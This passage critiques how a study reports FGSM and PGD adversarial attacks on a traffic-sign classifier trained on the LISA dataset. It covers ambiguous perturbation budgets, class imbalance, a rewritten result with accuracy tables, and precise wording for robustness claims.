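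The second description allows further values. If the software divided pixel values by the standard deviation of the training images, and that was 0.25, an ε of 0.10 added after that division would be only about 6.4/255. The published accuracies don't show which reading is right.

The difference affects how to judge the larger budgets. On the first reading, the top FGSM budget of 0.60 is 153/255, enough to turn any picture a uniform grey. On the second it is 76.5/255, which is still very large. Tadessa and colleagues conclude that modest perturbations reduce accuracy to less than 10% under both attacks. Under FGSM, however, accuracy first drops below 10% at ε = 0.30, which is not modest on either reading (76.5/255 or 38.25/255). The conclusion is more reasonable for PGD, which reduced accuracy to 5.19% at ε = 0.10.

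They also note that the larger perturbations become visible and eventually misleading. They don't say at which ε this happens, so a reader can't tell how many of the errors occurred on signs that people could still read.

### Why the study can't locate a threshold

At the smallest nonzero budget, each attack has already removed well over half of the classifier's correct answers. If accuracy falls linearly between the clean result and the first result under attack, half the correct answers are lost at a budget of 0.029 for PGD and 0.063 for FGSM. Each estimate is about 0.6 times the smallest budget that Tadessa and colleagues tried with that attack. The true value for PGD could lie almost anywhere between 0 and 0.05, the smallest PGD budget tested.

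The equal PGD results at 0.20 and 0.30 are also ambiguous. If the attack had no random start, its ten steps of 0.02 could change a pixel by at most 0.20, so it could not have used the larger budget, and the same 52 images would have been classified correctly both times. If it had a random start, the equal counts would be a coincidence, which is quite possible because the number of correctly classified images had fallen by only three between 0.15 and 0.20.

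The results pass two of the usual sanity tests. PGD lowers accuracy more than FGSM at every budget the two attacks share, and accuracy never rises as ε grows. But neither attack reduces accuracy to zero, and Tadessa and colleagues don't report results with more steps or with a gradient-free attack. A stronger attack may therefore defeat some of the images that the model still classifies correctly.

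### What one average says about 47 signs

LISA's classes are so uneven that very different classifiers could reach 84.93% accuracy. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) used a version with only the 16 most common sign types. That version has 6,834 images, or 87% of the 7,855 signs that LISA's creators labelled. A network could therefore reach 84.93% on the full set by classifying about 98% of the common signs correctly and misclassifying every example of the other 31 types.

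On Pavlitska and colleagues' smaller set, eight networks scored between 99.27% and 99.85%. This suggests that the rare signs caused many of the errors made by the network in the LISA study. It doesn't prove that the network was badly trained, since it had to distinguish almost three times as many signs. Pavlitska and colleagues also trained for 100 passes instead of 10, which may account for part of the difference.

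Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues (2019) report in *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* that LISA's classes range from 1,821 pictures of stop signs to only two of one speed-limit sign. A program that always answered "stop" would be right about 23% of the time, with or without an attack. That is better than the network did under either attack at any budget tested, though the program would be useless in a car. On this test set, 23% is a more useful comparison than the chance level a reader might assume for 47 classes, which is 1 in 47, or about 2%.

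The missing per-class results matter most for the stop sign. About 286 of the 1,234 test images should show one. Under PGD at 0.05, the network classified 153 images correctly, and anywhere from none to all of those could be stop signs. The consequences at a junction would be very different at those two extremes.

The images also limit what can be concluded about driving from the study. Møgelmose and colleagues, who include two of LISA's creators, warn that the dataset consists of sunny Californian scenes and direct anyone interested in bad weather elsewhere, though Tadessa and colleagues describe it as varied in weather.

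Results for one network may not hold for another, even on the same signs. Pavlitska and colleagues printed altered stop signs and filmed them while moving the camera closer. The attack made one LISA network output the attacker's chosen label every time but never worked on another. The alterations were visible patterns on the sign itself, so the results provide no information about ε, but they are a good reason to name the network in every claim.

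### The result rewritten

A fuller report of the same experiment could read as follows.

> The classifier, a network with three convolutional layers, distinguishes 47 types of American road sign. It correctly classifies 84.93% of unaltered LISA images (1,048 of 1,234, inferred from the percentages). White-box attacks that shift every pixel value by up to ε reduce accuracy to at most 12.40% at ε = 0.05 and at most 5.19% at ε = 0.10. The pixel scale is not reported, so ε = 0.05 may mean 12.75/255 or about 6.4/255. There are no results for ε between 0 and 0.05, where most of the fall in accuracy occurs. The results apply to one trained network and to images taken in sunny weather, and they do not show how a vehicle would behave.

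The results table covers both readings of the budget. The brackets show 95% Wilson intervals, which understate the real uncertainty because they treat the 1,234 images as independent.

| Stated ε | k/255 if added before normalisation | k/255 if added after (σ = 0.5) | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 84.93% (82.8–86.8) | 84.93% (82.8–86.8) |
| Between 0 and 0.05 | Below 12.75 | Below 6.4 | Missing | Missing |
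| 0.05 | 12.75 | 6.4 | Missing | 12.40% (10.7–14.4) |
| 0.10 | 25.5 | 12.75 | 17.26% (15.3–19.5) | 5.19% (4.1–6.6) |
| 0.15 | 38.25 | 19.1 | Missing | 4.46% (3.4–5.8) |
| 0.20 | 51 | 25.5 | 11.26% (9.6–13.1) | 4.21% (3.2–5.5) |
| 0.30 | 76.5 | 38.25 | 9.48% (8.0–11.2) | 4.21%, possibly with no change above 0.20 |
| 0.40 | 102 | 51 | 8.83% (7.4–10.5) | Missing |
| 0.50 | 127.5 | 63.75 | 7.86% (6.5–9.5) | Missing |
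| 0.60 | 153 | 76.5 | 7.29% (6.0–8.9) | Missing |

At the three largest budgets, the FGSM figures are not the best available. Every change that PGD made within 0.30 is also permitted at 0.60, so robust accuracy at 0.60 is at most 4.21%, regardless of the FGSM result.

A second table can cover the test conditions. Readers might mistake a blank cell for an oversight or a zero, so each missing value gets its own entry.

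| Item | Stated | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To measure the vulnerability of a sign classifier | Any particular attacker or source of noise |
| Norm | A gradient-sign step, which implies ℓ∞ | The name of the norm |
| Point of application | Inputs resized to 128 by 128 and normalised | The order of attack and normalisation; clipping; rounding |
| Ground for the upper limit | None | Evidence that people can read the attacked signs |
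| Attack settings | White-box access; PGD with 10 steps of 0.02 | Starting point, restarts, library |
| Test set | Same class proportions as the training set | Number of images and of physical signs |
| Per-class results | None | Accuracy and misreadings for all 47 signs |

Despite these gaps, the experiment shows that the network is highly vulnerable to an attacker who can alter its input within the stated budgets, provided the attack software kept to those budgets. Better attack settings could only lower the network's accuracy further.

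### Wording for claims of different strength

The verb in a claim should match the evidence. "Robust at 4/255" could mean that a weak attack failed, that a strong attack failed, or that a program proved no error exists. These invented examples use more exact wording.

| Wording | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Fails at" | One saved image, within the budget and still readable, that the classifier gets wrong | "The classifier fails at 4/255: it reads this stop sign as a speed limit." |
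| "Misclassifies at least" | An attack on a stated set of images | "At 4/255, it misclassifies at least 35% of the 1,000 test images." |
| "No error found at" | A strong attack, with its settings and sanity tests | "PGD with 1,000 steps and 10 random starts found no error at 1/255 in 1,000 images." |
| "Probably fewer than" | The same, on independent and representative images | "With 95% confidence, this attack would succeed on fewer than 0.3% of similar signs." |
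| "Verified up to" | A proof for each image counted | "The verifier proved that no change of up to 1/255 alters the label of 412 of the 1,000 images." |

For a single image, a report can use a successful attack and a robustness proof to bound the critical budget. If an attack first succeeds at 3/255 and a verifier has proved the image robust at 1/255, the report should give the critical budget as "between 1/255 and 3/255".

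When an attack finds no errors, the result depends on the attack as much as on the classifier, so the attack should be the subject of the sentence, as in "the attack found no errors at 1/255." A manufacturer that shortens this to "no errors at 1/255" is claiming that no errors exist, which a failed search does not prove.

"Verified up to" is the strongest wording, but it covers only the images tested and depends on the program that produced the proof. *Auto-ART* cites SoundnessBench, a benchmark that revealed bugs in three established verifiers, so the report should name the tool and its version. It should also say whether the proof covers the resizing and normalisation or only the network. In the last example, each of the other 588 images may be fragile, or the verifier may have run out of time on it, so the report should give the number in each group.
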